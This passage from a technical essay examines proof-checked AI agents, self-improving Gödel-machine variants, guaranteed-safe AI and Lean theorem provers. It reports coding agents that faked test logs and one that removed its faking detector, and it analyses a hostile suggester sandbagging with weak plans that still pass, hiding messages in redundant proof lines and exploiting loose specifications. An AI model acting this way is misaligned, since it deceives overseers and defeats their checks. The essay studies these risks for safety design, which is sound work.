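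*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer et al., 2024) also describes shields that give the learner a list of allowed actions before it chooses one. This would be hard to do in a suggester-verifier agent, because someone would have to find the proofs before the suggester had proposed anything. Neither method helps against a suggester that tries to trigger the fallback. The designers therefore need a fallback that they would accept as the agent's only behavior until they repair or replace the suggester.

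### Why a Gödel machine's default causes trouble

When Schmidhuber's Gödel machine has no proof, it carries on with the same code. Fallenstein and Soares treat this as a fallback policy that rewrites the machine into an identical one. To make a change, the machine has to prove that the change is better than carrying on as it is, and they argue that its theory T cannot prove this:

1. If T is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency. It therefore can't rule out that T contains a contradiction.
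2. With a contradiction in T, the verifier could accept any proposal.
3. The suggester might then happen to propose the best possible policy, with a proof that uses the contradiction.
4. T therefore can't rule out that carrying on would lead the machine to adopt the best possible policy, so T can't prove that any change is strictly better than carrying on.

Suppose the machine can prove that a change to its code is worth 0.80. Carrying on is actually worth 0.60, and the best possible policy is worth 0.95. The machine can't justify the change because it can't prove in T that carrying on is worth less than 0.95. If its default were instead to leave the heater at a fixed setting worth 0.50, the possible contradiction in T would not matter, because a fixed setting doesn't depend on proofs.

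If T is consistent, as most mathematicians believe ZFC is, the accident in step 3 can't happen. But the machine needs a proof of this, and T doesn't contain one. Unlike in the Löbian obstacle, where an agent can't prove that its successor is good enough, the machine here can't prove that its own default can be improved on.

Fallenstein and Soares give this argument informally, and it may not apply to every change. If a change affects only the price of electricity and leaves all later behavior the same, the unknown value of that behavior might cancel from both sides of the comparison. A proof in T could also rule out the accident by tracing everything the suggester will ever propose, but the machine would then have to do the whole search in advance.

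Even a proof that T is consistent might not be enough to show that today's change is better than carrying on. If the machine carries on, its suggester might find a much better policy tomorrow, with a valid proof, so the machine may need to prove what its search will fail to find. Braking or leaving a heater alone is much easier to compare with a proposal, because neither involves a search that might find something better.

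## How much ability is lost by insisting on proof?

Whenever a proof is missing, the agent takes its fallback action, even if the suggester's proposal was much better. How much ability the agent loses, and whether anyone can reduce that loss, depends on why the proof is missing.

Sometimes an action is good but the agent's theory can't prove it. Suppose an action is worth 1 if ZFC is consistent and 0 if it is not, while the default is worth 0.5. Nearly every mathematician would take the action, but an agent that uses ZFC can't justify it, because a consistent ZFC can't prove its own consistency. This example is contrived, but a similar problem arises in a more practical case, when an agent has to justify building a successor that uses the same theory. Designers can reduce this loss by adding axioms that they believe.

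In other cases a proof exists but is too long to find. Suppose a heating schedule beats the default under every combination of 40 yes-or-no conditions, such as whether each vent is open. A proof that handles each combination separately has 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) cases. At a million cases a second, a computer would need almost 13 days to write it. With 60 conditions it would need over 36,000 years. A better suggester might find a short argument that covers all the cases at once, so the loss of ability shrinks as search improves. Language models have recently made it much smaller in mathematics and software.

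The third possibility is that nobody has a formal model from which a proof could start. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) gives the example of adding a testing tool to an AI agent that writes software. The tool sounds useful, but its effect depends on how the agent's language model was trained, and a tool that suits one set-up may confuse the agent in another. Stronger axioms and faster search don't help here, because the designers need a better formal model.

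### Why Rice's theorem does not settle the matter

Rice's theorem seems to suggest that insisting on proof must sacrifice nearly all ability. It states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program's input-output behavior has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

For example, suppose a simple controller g has the property "answers 'heat' whenever the temperature is below 2 degrees". For any program p, we can write a new controller that first runs p and, once p stops, behaves like g. If p never stops, the new controller never answers, so it has the property exactly when p stops. An algorithm that could decide whether any controller has the property could also decide whether any program stops, which Turing proved impossible.

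But a suggester-verifier agent doesn't have to judge every program, because it can reject the new controller and use g, which does the same job and has an easy proof. Designers can restrict the agent to programs that are easy to analyze, such as those whose loops run a fixed number of times. Necula and Lee's four packet filters had no loops. This restriction reduces what the agent can do only if some useful behavior requires a program that is hard to analyze.

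Large neural networks may be such programs. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark describes one way around the problem. An automated method analyzed a network that had learned to add numbers and wrote Python code for the algorithm it found. The researchers then used Dafny, a verification language, to prove that this algorithm adds any numbers correctly, even those outside the training data. Tegmark calls this a toy example, and it is unclear whether the method could work for a skill that nobody can write down as a short algorithm.

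Schmidhuber (2009) notes in *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel* that Rice's theorem concerns functions with infinitely many possible inputs, whereas a real machine meets only finitely many events in its lifetime. A proof can in principle cover finitely many cases one by one, although it may be far too long to find.

### How a Gödel machine rewrites itself

The Gödel machine applies the proof requirement to all of its own software. It runs for a single lifetime, divided into time steps, and its utility is typically the expected total reward over the rest of that lifetime. It starts by running an ordinary problem solver, which interacts with the environment and may perform quite poorly, alongside a proof searcher. Its axioms describe the hardware, the initial software, the costs and rewards, the laws of probability and whatever the designers know about the environment.

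A rewrite happens in four steps:

1. The searcher runs a "proof technique", a program that generates proofs. It can read the rest of the machine's software, including the searcher's own code.
2. The proof technique writes a candidate program, called switchprog, and builds a proof about it line by line. It can also turn the current contents of part of the memory, such as a sensor reading, into a line of the proof.
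3. An instruction called "check" tests whether the last line is the target theorem, which states that handing control to switchprog at a certain time t has a higher utility than not doing so.
4. If it is, and there is still enough time before t, the machine waits until t and then runs switchprog. This program may replace all the software, including the proof searcher.

The searcher must divide its time among many proof techniques. Each technique has a probability, which is higher for shorter techniques. In phase i, a technique with probability P may run for 2ⁱ × P steps. In phase 10, a technique with probability 1/8 gets 128 steps and one with probability 1/1,024 gets one step. Each new phase doubles these step limits.

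Schmidhuber proves that this search takes at most a constant factor longer than the fastest proof technique would take by itself. But the factor is proportional to 1/P, where P is the technique's probability, and it can be enormous. If techniques are built from 10 instructions, a technique 20 instructions long has a probability of 10⁻²⁰. At a billion steps a second, the search could take over 3,000 years to reach that technique's first step. Schmidhuber expects the machine to replace its searcher once it can prove that a faster one is worthwhile, but the slow searcher has to find that proof.

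### What "globally optimal" means

Schmidhuber also proves that every rewrite the machine makes is "globally optimal". If the machine does not switch, it goes on searching, so the utility of not switching already includes the value of any rewrite it might find later. A proof that switching is better therefore also shows that it is better than waiting for another rewrite.

Suppose the available rewrite is worth 0.80. If the machine keeps searching instead, it has a 20% chance of finding one worth 0.95, and otherwise it stays as it is, which is worth 0.60. Searching is therefore worth 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.60 = 0.67. This is less than 0.80, so switching is optimal in Schmidhuber's sense, even though a better program exists.

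His theorem assumes that the machine's theory is consistent, though strictly the theory also has to be right about its target theorems. The theorem doesn't guarantee that any rewrite will happen, since a machine that never finds a proof satisfies it too.

There may be very few useful rewrites that the machine can prove are useful because, as Fallenstein and Soares argued, it can't rule out that its own search will happen to find the best possible policy. Schmidhuber thinks some of these proofs are easy. Doubling the speed of a subroutine may be worth the small effort of making the change, whatever the exact utilities are. He also describes an agent with an empty fridge at 8 p.m., when the shops close at 8:30. It may be able to prove that it should set off at once and choose the route later. For this example he uses a weaker target theorem, with ≥ instead of >, which lets the machine make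 a change as soon as it can prove that the change does no harm. Both examples are plausible but informal.

Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore any improvement it can't prove with its axioms, time and memory. He says this shouldn't worry us, because without a proof "humans cannot do much either". That is hard to accept, since people adopt medicines and computer programs after trying them out, usually without a proof that they will help.

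### Testing instead of proving

The Darwin Gödel Machine of Zhang and colleagues does the same with changes to its own code. It starts with one coding agent, which consists of a fixed language model and a program that gives the model tools and instructions. In each round, the system picks an agent from its archive, favoring those with high scores and few offspring. That agent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code to produce a new agent. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

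After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks it attempted from SWE-bench, a set of real problems in Python projects, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The successful changes included a tool that edits part of a file instead of replacing the whole file, and a routine that makes several attempts and picks the best. The changes also helped with a newer language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with which the first agent's code scored 19.0% on SWE-bench and the improved code scored 59.5%.

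The Darwin Gödel Machine could not have made these changes if it had needed a proof, because nobody has a formal model of how a language model will use a new tool. It also benefited from changes that lowered scores at first. Two ancestors of its best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents, so a rule that kept only agents that outscored their parents would have cut off the lineage that produced it.

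*Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's own score poorly predicts how good its descendants will be. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the correlation between the two was only 0.285 in the Darwin Gödel Machine, where 1 would be a perfect match. The paper's system instead pools the results of an agent and all its descendants, and this pooled measure had a correlation of 0.778. Suppose agent A passes 12 of 20 tests and its descendants pass 20 of 80, while agent B passes 8 of 20 and its descendants pass 50 of 80. A has the better score, but the pooled pass rate is 32% for A and 58% for B, so the system is more likely to build on B.

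The Huxley-Gödel Machine's best agent solved 56.7% of the 60 tasks, compared with 53.3% for the Darwin Gödel Machine's. This two-task difference could easily be chance. The saving in computing time is more convincing, at 517 processor hours instead of 1,231. In a longer run on all 500 tasks, the score rose from 53.2% to 61.4%.

Wang's team, which included Schmidhuber, also proved that a system with exact measures of how good each agent's descendants would become could reproduce a Gödel machine's decisions. The proof assumes that proofs use no resources, that only the final agent matters and that the system can repeat any trial under the same conditions. Schmidhuber's original machine cannot restart for another trial, and its search for proofs uses its own computing time. The theorem doesn't guarantee the Huxley-Gödel Machine's choices, because that machine can only estimate how good an agent's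 descendants will become.

Both systems use a fixed test, and an agent can stop improving once the test no longer separates good versions from better ones. The system in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) is meant to prevent this by improving its evaluators along with its agents. The paper reports that the system's best coding agent passed 82.1% of unseen tasks on the DeepSWE benchmark. A similar system with fixed evaluators reached 75.0%, and the underlying model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 68.8% at the same reasoning effort without the evolved code.

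Scores from different evaluators cannot be compared, so when the system changes its evaluator, it deletes every score that depended on the old one. Iacob and colleagues show that the mathematical analysis of the Huxley-Gödel Machine then applies between evaluator changes. They also limit how much worse a new evaluator can be. If the system measures each evaluator's accuracy on a fixed set of trusted examples to within 0.03, the replacement for an evaluator with a true accuracy of 0.80 will have a true accuracy of at least 0.74. This limit applies only to accuracy on those examples.

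### What testing gives up

Unlike a proof, a test covers only the cases that someone tried, and the agent may interfere with the result.

Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes some agents that wrote fake logs showing their code had passed tests they had never run. The agents later read these logs and treated the code as tested. The researchers then rewarded agents for not faking tool use. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers used to detect the faking, although it had been told not to. The researchers noticed because the system keeps a history of every change.

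A proof checker would not have accepted a fake log, because it checks the evidence itself. But if the target theorem had been "the detector will report fewer inventions", the agent could have made it true by removing the markers and then supplied a valid proof. Designers who choose the wrong measure of success have the same problem with proofs as with tests.

### Can proof reach the physical world?

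Some researchers see the missing models as a reason to build better ones. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose that AI systems in critical roles should come with a quantitative safety guarantee. This requires a world model, which describes how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, and a safety specification, which defines acceptable effects. A verifier then shows that the system meets the specification according to the model. The guarantee can be a proof that the system is always safe or an upper limit on the probability of harm.

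They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade. Once engineers understood the theory better, the rate fell below 0.4% per decade. They argue that testing alone can't make AI that reliable.

A model can allow for a range of human behavior, and the verifier can check the system against all of it. Dalrymple and colleagues don't expect anyone to predict exactly what people will do. Suppose a kitchen robot takes half a second to stop, and the model lets a person move in any direction at up to 2 meters per second. The person could come 1 meter closer in that time, so the robot has to start braking whenever someone is within 1 meter plus its own stopping distance. The proof doesn't depend on guessing where the person will go, but the robot will often stop for someone who was only walking past.

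A model can include its own uncertainty, which is one reply to the objection that the world is too complex to model. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001, this bound is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. A strong guarantee over many steps therefore needs an extremely accurate model.

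They next argue that an AI system can be a serious danger only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, which would mean that sufficiently accurate models are possible. This seems right, but such a model might exist only inside a neural network, in a form that nobody can check. Finally, they point out that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Testing does have one advantage, because a drone on a test flight flies in real wind, including gusts that no designer thought to model.

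Tegmark and Steve Omohundro made a related proposal in 2023, which Dalrymple and colleagues summarize. It starts with simple components, such as sensors and memory chips, that reveal any tampering and come with proofs of how they behave. Engineers would combine these into larger systems and use the proofs about the parts to prove properties of the whole. Possible early products include DNA synthesizers that provably can't make certain pathogens and AI chips that work only in a certain place or for a limited time.

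Dickson (2024) argues in detail against these hopes in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Engineers proved that the software of NASA's Perseverance lander was free of certain bugs, but proved nothing about the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. If that is right, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%. Dickson accepts that engineers calculate how likely a bridge is to fail, but calls the results estimates rather than guarantees.

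Living things are much harder to model than bridges. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Dickson argues that to prove a new virus harmless, one would have to simulate years of its effects on a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells, and measure that body in enough detail to start the simulation. Even with a proof about a DNA synthesizer, a buyer would still have to check that their machine matches the one in the proof, with no hidden changes or faulty parts.

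A commenter on the essay calls this a straw man, because the proposal was for synthesizers that can't make certain pathogens, which requires no simulation of the body. A machine can compare each order with a list of forbidden sequences, and a proof that it always does so is mostly about software. But this narrower theorem also protects people less, since a dangerous sequence that isn't on the list can pass. The two sides are partly talking about different theorems, and proof looks practical for checking orders against a list but very far off for showing that a piece of DNA will never harm anyone.

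Specifications raise a similar difficulty. Dalrymple and colleagues admit that "harm" is vague, and that a measure which usually tracks harm may stop tracking it once a powerful system optimizes for that measure. They suggest specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so it gains nothing by optimizing further. For self-driving cars, they suggest monitors that check whether the model's assumptions still hold, and a backup system with a simpler specification that relies on weaker assumptions. Like a fallback policy, the backup can take over when the monitor detects that a proof no longer applies.

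Other critics object to how much is claimed for formal verification. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, likes formal verification but thinks many papers promise too much. Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that there are fundamental limits to specifying correct behavior, and proves that even simplified versions of one verification problem are NP-complete. That result is less of a problem for a suggester-verifier agent, because solutions to NP-complete problems are quick to check and the agent can reject any proposal that arrives without one.

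### The Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. Its founders hoped this would persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies what the AI does.

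The programme has since cancelled a plan to fund a team that would train specialized AI for this work. Dalrymple, then its director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he made this decision because general-purpose models were improving so fast that he expected them to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. The programme moved the £18 million into tools for writing models, specifications and proofs.

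His successor, Nora Ammann, published a new plan in May 2026. She writes in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now focuses on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists £22 million for eight projects on whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure.

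This brings the programme closer to what Dickson thought formal verification could do, although ARIA's stated reasons are the speed of AI progress and the need for quick results, not a failure to model the physical world. Insisting on proof sacrifices the least ability in software, because the code supplies most of the model. Ammann expects that as proofs become easy to produce, people will mainly have to examine specifications and assumptions, and the programme is funding tools to help them. One specification she suggests would limit the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing, much like the comparison with a fallback in the 2014 design. The plan still includes balancing electricity grids and designing clinical trials, which require someone to model power stations or patients before anything can be proved.

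## What do language models paired with proof checkers show?

Language models that write formal proofs are the most capable suggesters built so far. They are huge and often make mistakes, and nobody can confirm that their reasoning is sound by inspecting it. A proof checker, such as Lean's kernel, checks their proofs. By late 2026, such pairs had produced machine-checked proofs of some of the hardest theorems in mathematics.

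### How the loop works

*AutoformBench* (2026), a benchmark of advanced mathematics in Lean, gives a model a file with a theorem to prove. Where the proof should be, the file contains the word "sorry", which Lean accepts as a placeholder. The model then works in a loop:

1. It searches the Mathlib library for useful results.
2. It replaces "sorry" with an attempted proof, adding its own definitions and lemmas if Mathlib lacks them.
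3. It compiles the file. Lean either accepts the proof or returns error messages.
4. If there are errors, it revises the proof and compiles again.

A model that gives up before using a tenth of its budget gets a message telling it that it has not worked hard enough.

The error messages are useful because they are specific. To prove "Q and P" from "P and Q", for example, a model can split the goal into two parts, Q and P. If the model offers the proof of P for the first part, Lean reports that this part requires a proof of Q, and the model can swap the two proofs.

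Developers can also train the model on proofs that Lean accepts, without having a person grade them. A convincing but invalid argument earns no reward unless the checker has a flaw that the model can exploit.

### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind built AlphaProof around this loop. According to *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* by Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), its neural network has 3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. It first learned from code and mathematical text, then from about 300,000 steps of human-written proofs in Mathlib. The network takes the goals that remain to be proved, suggests tactics and estimates how many more steps the proof needs. A search program tries the suggestions in Lean, discards the invalid ones and uses the estimates to decide where to look next.

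The network then learned by trial and error, which required far more formal problems than people had written. The researchers used a language model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements, with several versions of each problem. AlphaProof tried to prove some of these statements and disprove others. Many translations were wrong, but this did little harm because AlphaProof could still learn from a valid proof of a mistranslated statement.

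AlphaProof's search loses one point for each tactic, which encourages short proofs. When a proof splits into branches, only the longest one counts. Branches of 6 and 7 tactics therefore score better than branches of 2 and 10, even though the second pair has fewer tactics in total. This rewards AlphaProof for dividing a hard problem into parts of similar difficulty.

While searching, the software takes shortcuts that would invalidate a finished proof. For instance, it works on one branch by temporarily closing the others with an axiom that can prove anything. So when the search ends, the standard Lean program checks the complete proof, and another command confirms that the proof relies only on Lean's three usual axioms. This last check would expose a leftover shortcut, so people don't have to trust the search software.

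AlphaProof trains further while trying to solve each of the hardest problems. A language model writes hundreds of thousands of variations on the problem, such as simpler cases and possible lemmas, and AlphaProof trains on these along with the original. The table shows how more computing improved its results on two sets of problems that were not in its earlier training. One has 258 problems from past International Mathematical Olympiads (IMO), the leading contest for school students, and the other has 189 from the Putnam, a contest for undergraduates.

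| Average computing per problem, on one of Google's AI chips | IMO problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 days, with extra training | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 days, with extra training | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The previous best system had solved 5.3% of the Putnam problems. AlphaProof solved 27.9%, but it needed 360,000 times as much computing to reach 56.1%. With the most computing, it solved 75.7% of the IMO problems in number theory but only 20.3% of those in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement.

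AlphaProof also attempted the 2024 IMO as soon as the problems came out. It solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including one that only five human contestants solved. Each solution took two to three days, far longer than contestants get. A separate geometry system solved a fourth problem, bringing the total to 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal.

Some of these problems ask for an answer as well as a proof. Another model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, supplied 500 guesses for each of them, and AlphaProof tried to disprove the guesses before looking for a proof. It eliminated 99% of the wrong guesses for one problem and 98% for another, but only 7% for the hardest. The guesses were useful even though most were wrong, because the checker made them safe to use.

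### The provers of 2026

AlphaProof's scores no longer look high. *Numina Fuse* (2026) cites the leaderboard of PutnamBench, a collection of 672 Putnam problems in Lean, where five provers had solved every problem by the end of September. Solutions to old Putnam problems are easy to find in ordinary language, so models may have read many of them. The proofs are still valid, but a new contest better tests whether a model can find ideas for itself. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that AxiomProver and the open-source Numina-Lean-Agent each solved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam.

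The last few problems were expensive to solve. The company Logical Intelligence ran its prover, *Aleph prover*, in stages with increasing spending limits. The first run, with a limit of $100 per problem, left 172 unsolved. The next run, with a limit of $300, solved 137 of those, and a run with a limit of $1,000 solved 31 of the remaining 35. Such costs matter for an agent because every decision needs its own proof.

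Models are now also used for mathematical research. In May 2026, Google DeepMind announced that AlphaProof Nexus had solved, without human help, nine problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, according to Lean. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) reports that AxiomProver has sometimes produced a complete, checked proof for an open research problem in about 24 hours.

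Formalizing known proofs has become much faster too. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture took about 20 years of human work and has about 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which its model had written in 11 days. This was the last theorem on a well-known list of 100 formalization challenges, according to Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog about Lean.

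The company Axiom formalized an even larger proof, the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The original proof fills thousands of journal pages. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues describe a version with 43.1 million lines in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. During the work, they found a problem in one of the published arguments and had to use a different argument.

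No person could read proofs of this size, so readers depend on the checker, and running the checker is no longer trivial. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to examine its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer quickly ran out of memory, as he recounts in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). He could compile the proof only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He had also put the files in a sandbox, because compiling AI-written Lean code can run commands on the computer, including ones that delete files. A suggester's proof can therefore do harm while it is being checked, unless the verifier reads it as plain data or compiles it in isolation.

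### The October release

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers written by an internal model, reporting progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) that OpenAI withdrew three papers the next day and also revised 14 others, in some cases to repair proofs or correct statements. A sign error had broken an argument in one of the withdrawn papers, and the other two used a construction that depended on it.

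About 45% of the 722 papers came with some Lean code, but Xena notes that the three withdrawn papers did not. Lean would have rejected the step with the wrong sign, so a complete formal proof would have exposed the mistake and kept the other two papers from building on it.

The withdrawals are only weak evidence that the checked papers are more reliable, though. All three came from a single error, and about 55% of the papers had no Lean code, so the error would more likely than not have been in an unchecked paper even if checking made no difference. Knowing how the checker works is a better reason to trust the checked results.

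### Programs with proofs

The same loop can produce software. The model receives a specification and must return a program and a proof that the program meets it, as in the AI conversion of the zlib compression library. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) covers mathematics and software, and *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) concentrates on software.

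Necula and Lee had to write the loop invariant for their checksum routine by hand. A language model can guess such an invariant, and the checker rejects it if it fails. A wrong guess wastes some computing time but can't make a faulty program pass.

Here the model also chooses the program that the theorem is about, a freedom it lacks in pure mathematics. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it, and the proof is very short. The specification must also require that the output contain the same items as the input. A model that searches for the easiest proof may well find such gaps without intending to cheat.

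### What carries over to agents

In mathematics, a simple checker does not limit how capable the suggester can be. Lean's kernel cannot solve an Olympiad problem, but it can check a solution that nearly every contestant missed. Provers went from solving a few percent of Putnam problems to solving all of them, and nobody had to design a more sophisticated kernel to check the proofs. This is good evidence for the central idea of the suggester-verifier design, that people can use a search much more capable than the program that checks its results.

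But the result depends on the goal being a theorem. A mathematician who asks for a proof loses nothing by rejecting everything else, whereas an agent that requires proof before acting may have to give up the best action.

Failing to find a proof is also unusually harmless for the mathematical systems. When AlphaProof failed to solve the two combinatorics problems at the 2024 IMO, it used up computing time but changed nothing else, and it could have tried again the next day. A train controller, by contrast, has to either brake or keep going even when it finds no proof.

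These systems also don't have to approve a successor that will check its own proofs. AlphaProof's main training changed the network in each of about a million steps. In the terms of the 2014 design, this replaced the suggester about a million times, and nobody proved that any of the changes was an improvement. That was safe, and the Löbian obstacle never came up, because the same kernel checked every version's proofs. AlphaProof therefore supports the option of letting a suggester change freely under a fixed verifier, but it provides no evidence about how an agent could replace the verifier with one that uses an equally strong theory.

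### When the theorem is the wrong one

As Pollack warned, a checker can't verify that a formal statement means what people intended. An example from Xena is Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. One could write this in Lean as "for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ". Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

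People would at least notice this mistake, since nobody could prove the statement. Mistakes that make a theorem too easy are worse. If a problem's assumptions contradict each other, for example, a prover can "solve" it without doing the intended mathematics. Hubert and colleagues found both kinds of mistake in miniF2F, a widely used set of contest problems, and had to correct them before testing AlphaProof.

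PutnamBench also contained errors. Aleph had each problem in both English and Lean, and Logical Intelligence says that Aleph fixed 27 misstated problems, about 4% of the total, while working on their proofs. The fixes were helpful, and the company submitted the results to PutnamBench's creators for verification, but they also meant that an untrusted prover was rewriting the theorems it had to prove. The suggester-verifier design prevents this by having the verifier construct the target theorem.

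*AutoformBench* tells its models not to change the statement, but a model can ignore that instruction. A safer method is to have someone trusted write the statement in a separate file and use a program to compare it with what the model proved. In *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (2025), a discussion he opened on a Lean forum, Jason Rute recommended testing one such program, called Comparator. Another participant, Niels Voss, explained that if the proof and the statement share a file, untrusted code can change the statement's meaning without changing its text, for instance by redefining addition.

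Comparator can't help if the trusted statement is wrong. In the same discussion, Boris Alexeev called misstated theorems the biggest problem when nobody is trying to cheat.

Leaving the translation to a model is convenient but risky. Before the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof's translator got 60% of a sample of 50 IMO problems right on its first attempt, and only a third of those in combinatorics. In a side experiment at the contest, it correctly translated the three problems that AlphaProof solved. AlphaProof worked from statements written by people, because the judges mainly wanted to test whether it could solve the formal problems, not translate them. Even experts failed to formalize one of the combinatorics problems on the first day. Models have since become much better. Wrong translations did little harm in AlphaProof's training, but they would matter a great deal if someone relied on the theorem.

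Sometimes the formal theorem is correct but isn't the paper's main result. Of 290 theorems in OpenAI's October release that came with Lean code, Xena counts about 38 where the code does not state the main theorem. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra that dates from 1960. The headline theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4, an impressive but different result. OpenAI never said the code covered the main theorem, but a reader who saw only that the paper "comes with a Lean proof" could easily assume it did.

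The statement can be very long. The formal classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, many of them in a library written by AI. As of November 2026, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases on the list. He considers the existence of the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right.

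This makes sense up to a point. If a wrong definition left a real group off the list, the theorem would be false and should be impossible to prove. But a definition that was too broad would make the theorem easier to prove. Axiom's agents probably weren't relying on such a mistake, since they followed the published proof, but a hostile suggester would look for one.

For a suggester-verifier agent, the definition of EU would probably be closer to the 5,600 lines behind the classification than to the one line that states Fermat's Last Theorem. The agent's designers would also have less to check their definition against than the mathematicians did, who could compare the formal version with a published theorem and its proof.

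## What can the suggester still do with proposals that pass?

If the checker is perfect, the theory T is sound, and the suggester can affect the world only through its proposals, then the agent does at least as well as its fallback policy, according to EU. But the target theorem sets only a minimum, so if the suggester can prove it for several actions, the suggester decides which of them the agent takes.

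### A floor without a ceiling

The greenhouse agent's fallback is worth 0.50. Suppose the suggester has found and proved eleven plans for tonight, worth 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and so on up to 0.60. Here are three of them:

| Plan | Expected utility | Electricity used |
|---|---|---|
| Seal the gaps, then heat only during the coldest hours | 0.60 | 20 kWh |
| Heat all night with the fans running | 0.54 | 90 kWh |
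| Move a few pots away from the door | 0.51 | 40 kWh |

A suggester that wants to help the owner proposes the first plan, and one that an electricity supplier built to sell power proposes the second. A suggester that wants the owner to gain as little as possible could return nothing, which leaves the agent with 0.50, but the designers might then replace it. If it instead proposes the third plan every night, it appears to be working. The verifier can't tell that the suggester is holding back, because a proof that 0.51 is at least 0.50 contains no information about the plan worth 0.60.

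The suggester has the same freedom when it chooses among successors that pass.

A suggester can waste this freedom without being hostile. *ProofOptimizer* (Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes theorem provers that were rewarded in training only for correct proofs, regardless of length. Their proofs are correct but full of redundant steps, and one proof of a 2025 Olympiad problem has 4,357 lines. According to *LeanPolish* (2026), this is typical of provers trained only on success or failure. Similarly, a suggester rewarded only for getting proposals accepted has no reason to prefer 0.60 to 0.51, and it will probably settle for whichever is easier to prove.

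### Measuring the freedom that remains

We can measure the suggester's freedom in bits by taking the base-2 logarithm of the number of acceptable answers. A choice between two answers is one bit, and the eleven plans give the suggester about 3.5 bits.

For a larger example, suppose a plan sets the heater to one of four levels in each of ten hours. There are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 such plans, so a suggester with no verifier has 20 bits of freedom. If only 1,024 of the plans have a proof, the verifier reduces this freedom to 10 bits.

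These 10 bits limit how much the suggester can change the odds. If the agent picked one of the 1,024 plans at random, each would have a 1 in 1,024 chance, but the suggester can make any one of them certain. In general, k bits of freedom can multiply the probability of a result by at most 2ᵏ, compared with a random choice among the same answers. The number of bits doesn't measure how good or bad the answers are. Letting the suggester choose among 1,024 harmless plans is safer than letting it choose between two plans when one would be a disaster.

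A weak specification can leave the suggester a lot of freedom. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that should return the largest number in a list, but whose specification requires only that the result is not negative. For the list 5, 3, 7, a program that returns 0 passes. If the result is a signed 32-bit integer, 2³¹ answers pass, so the specification leaves 31 bits of freedom, whereas the right specification leaves none because it accepts only 7.

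The suggester can also make choices within the proof. If a proof has 1,000 redundant lines, and the suggester can include or omit each one, those choices can encode 1,000 bits, or a message of about 125 characters. This doesn't affect the agent if only the verifier reads the proof, but it could matter if people read it. In a comment on Paul Christiano's LessWrong post *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010), the user jimrandomh described the danger as a correct answer with its "degrees of freedom besides correctness optimized against you".

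### What the specification leaves out

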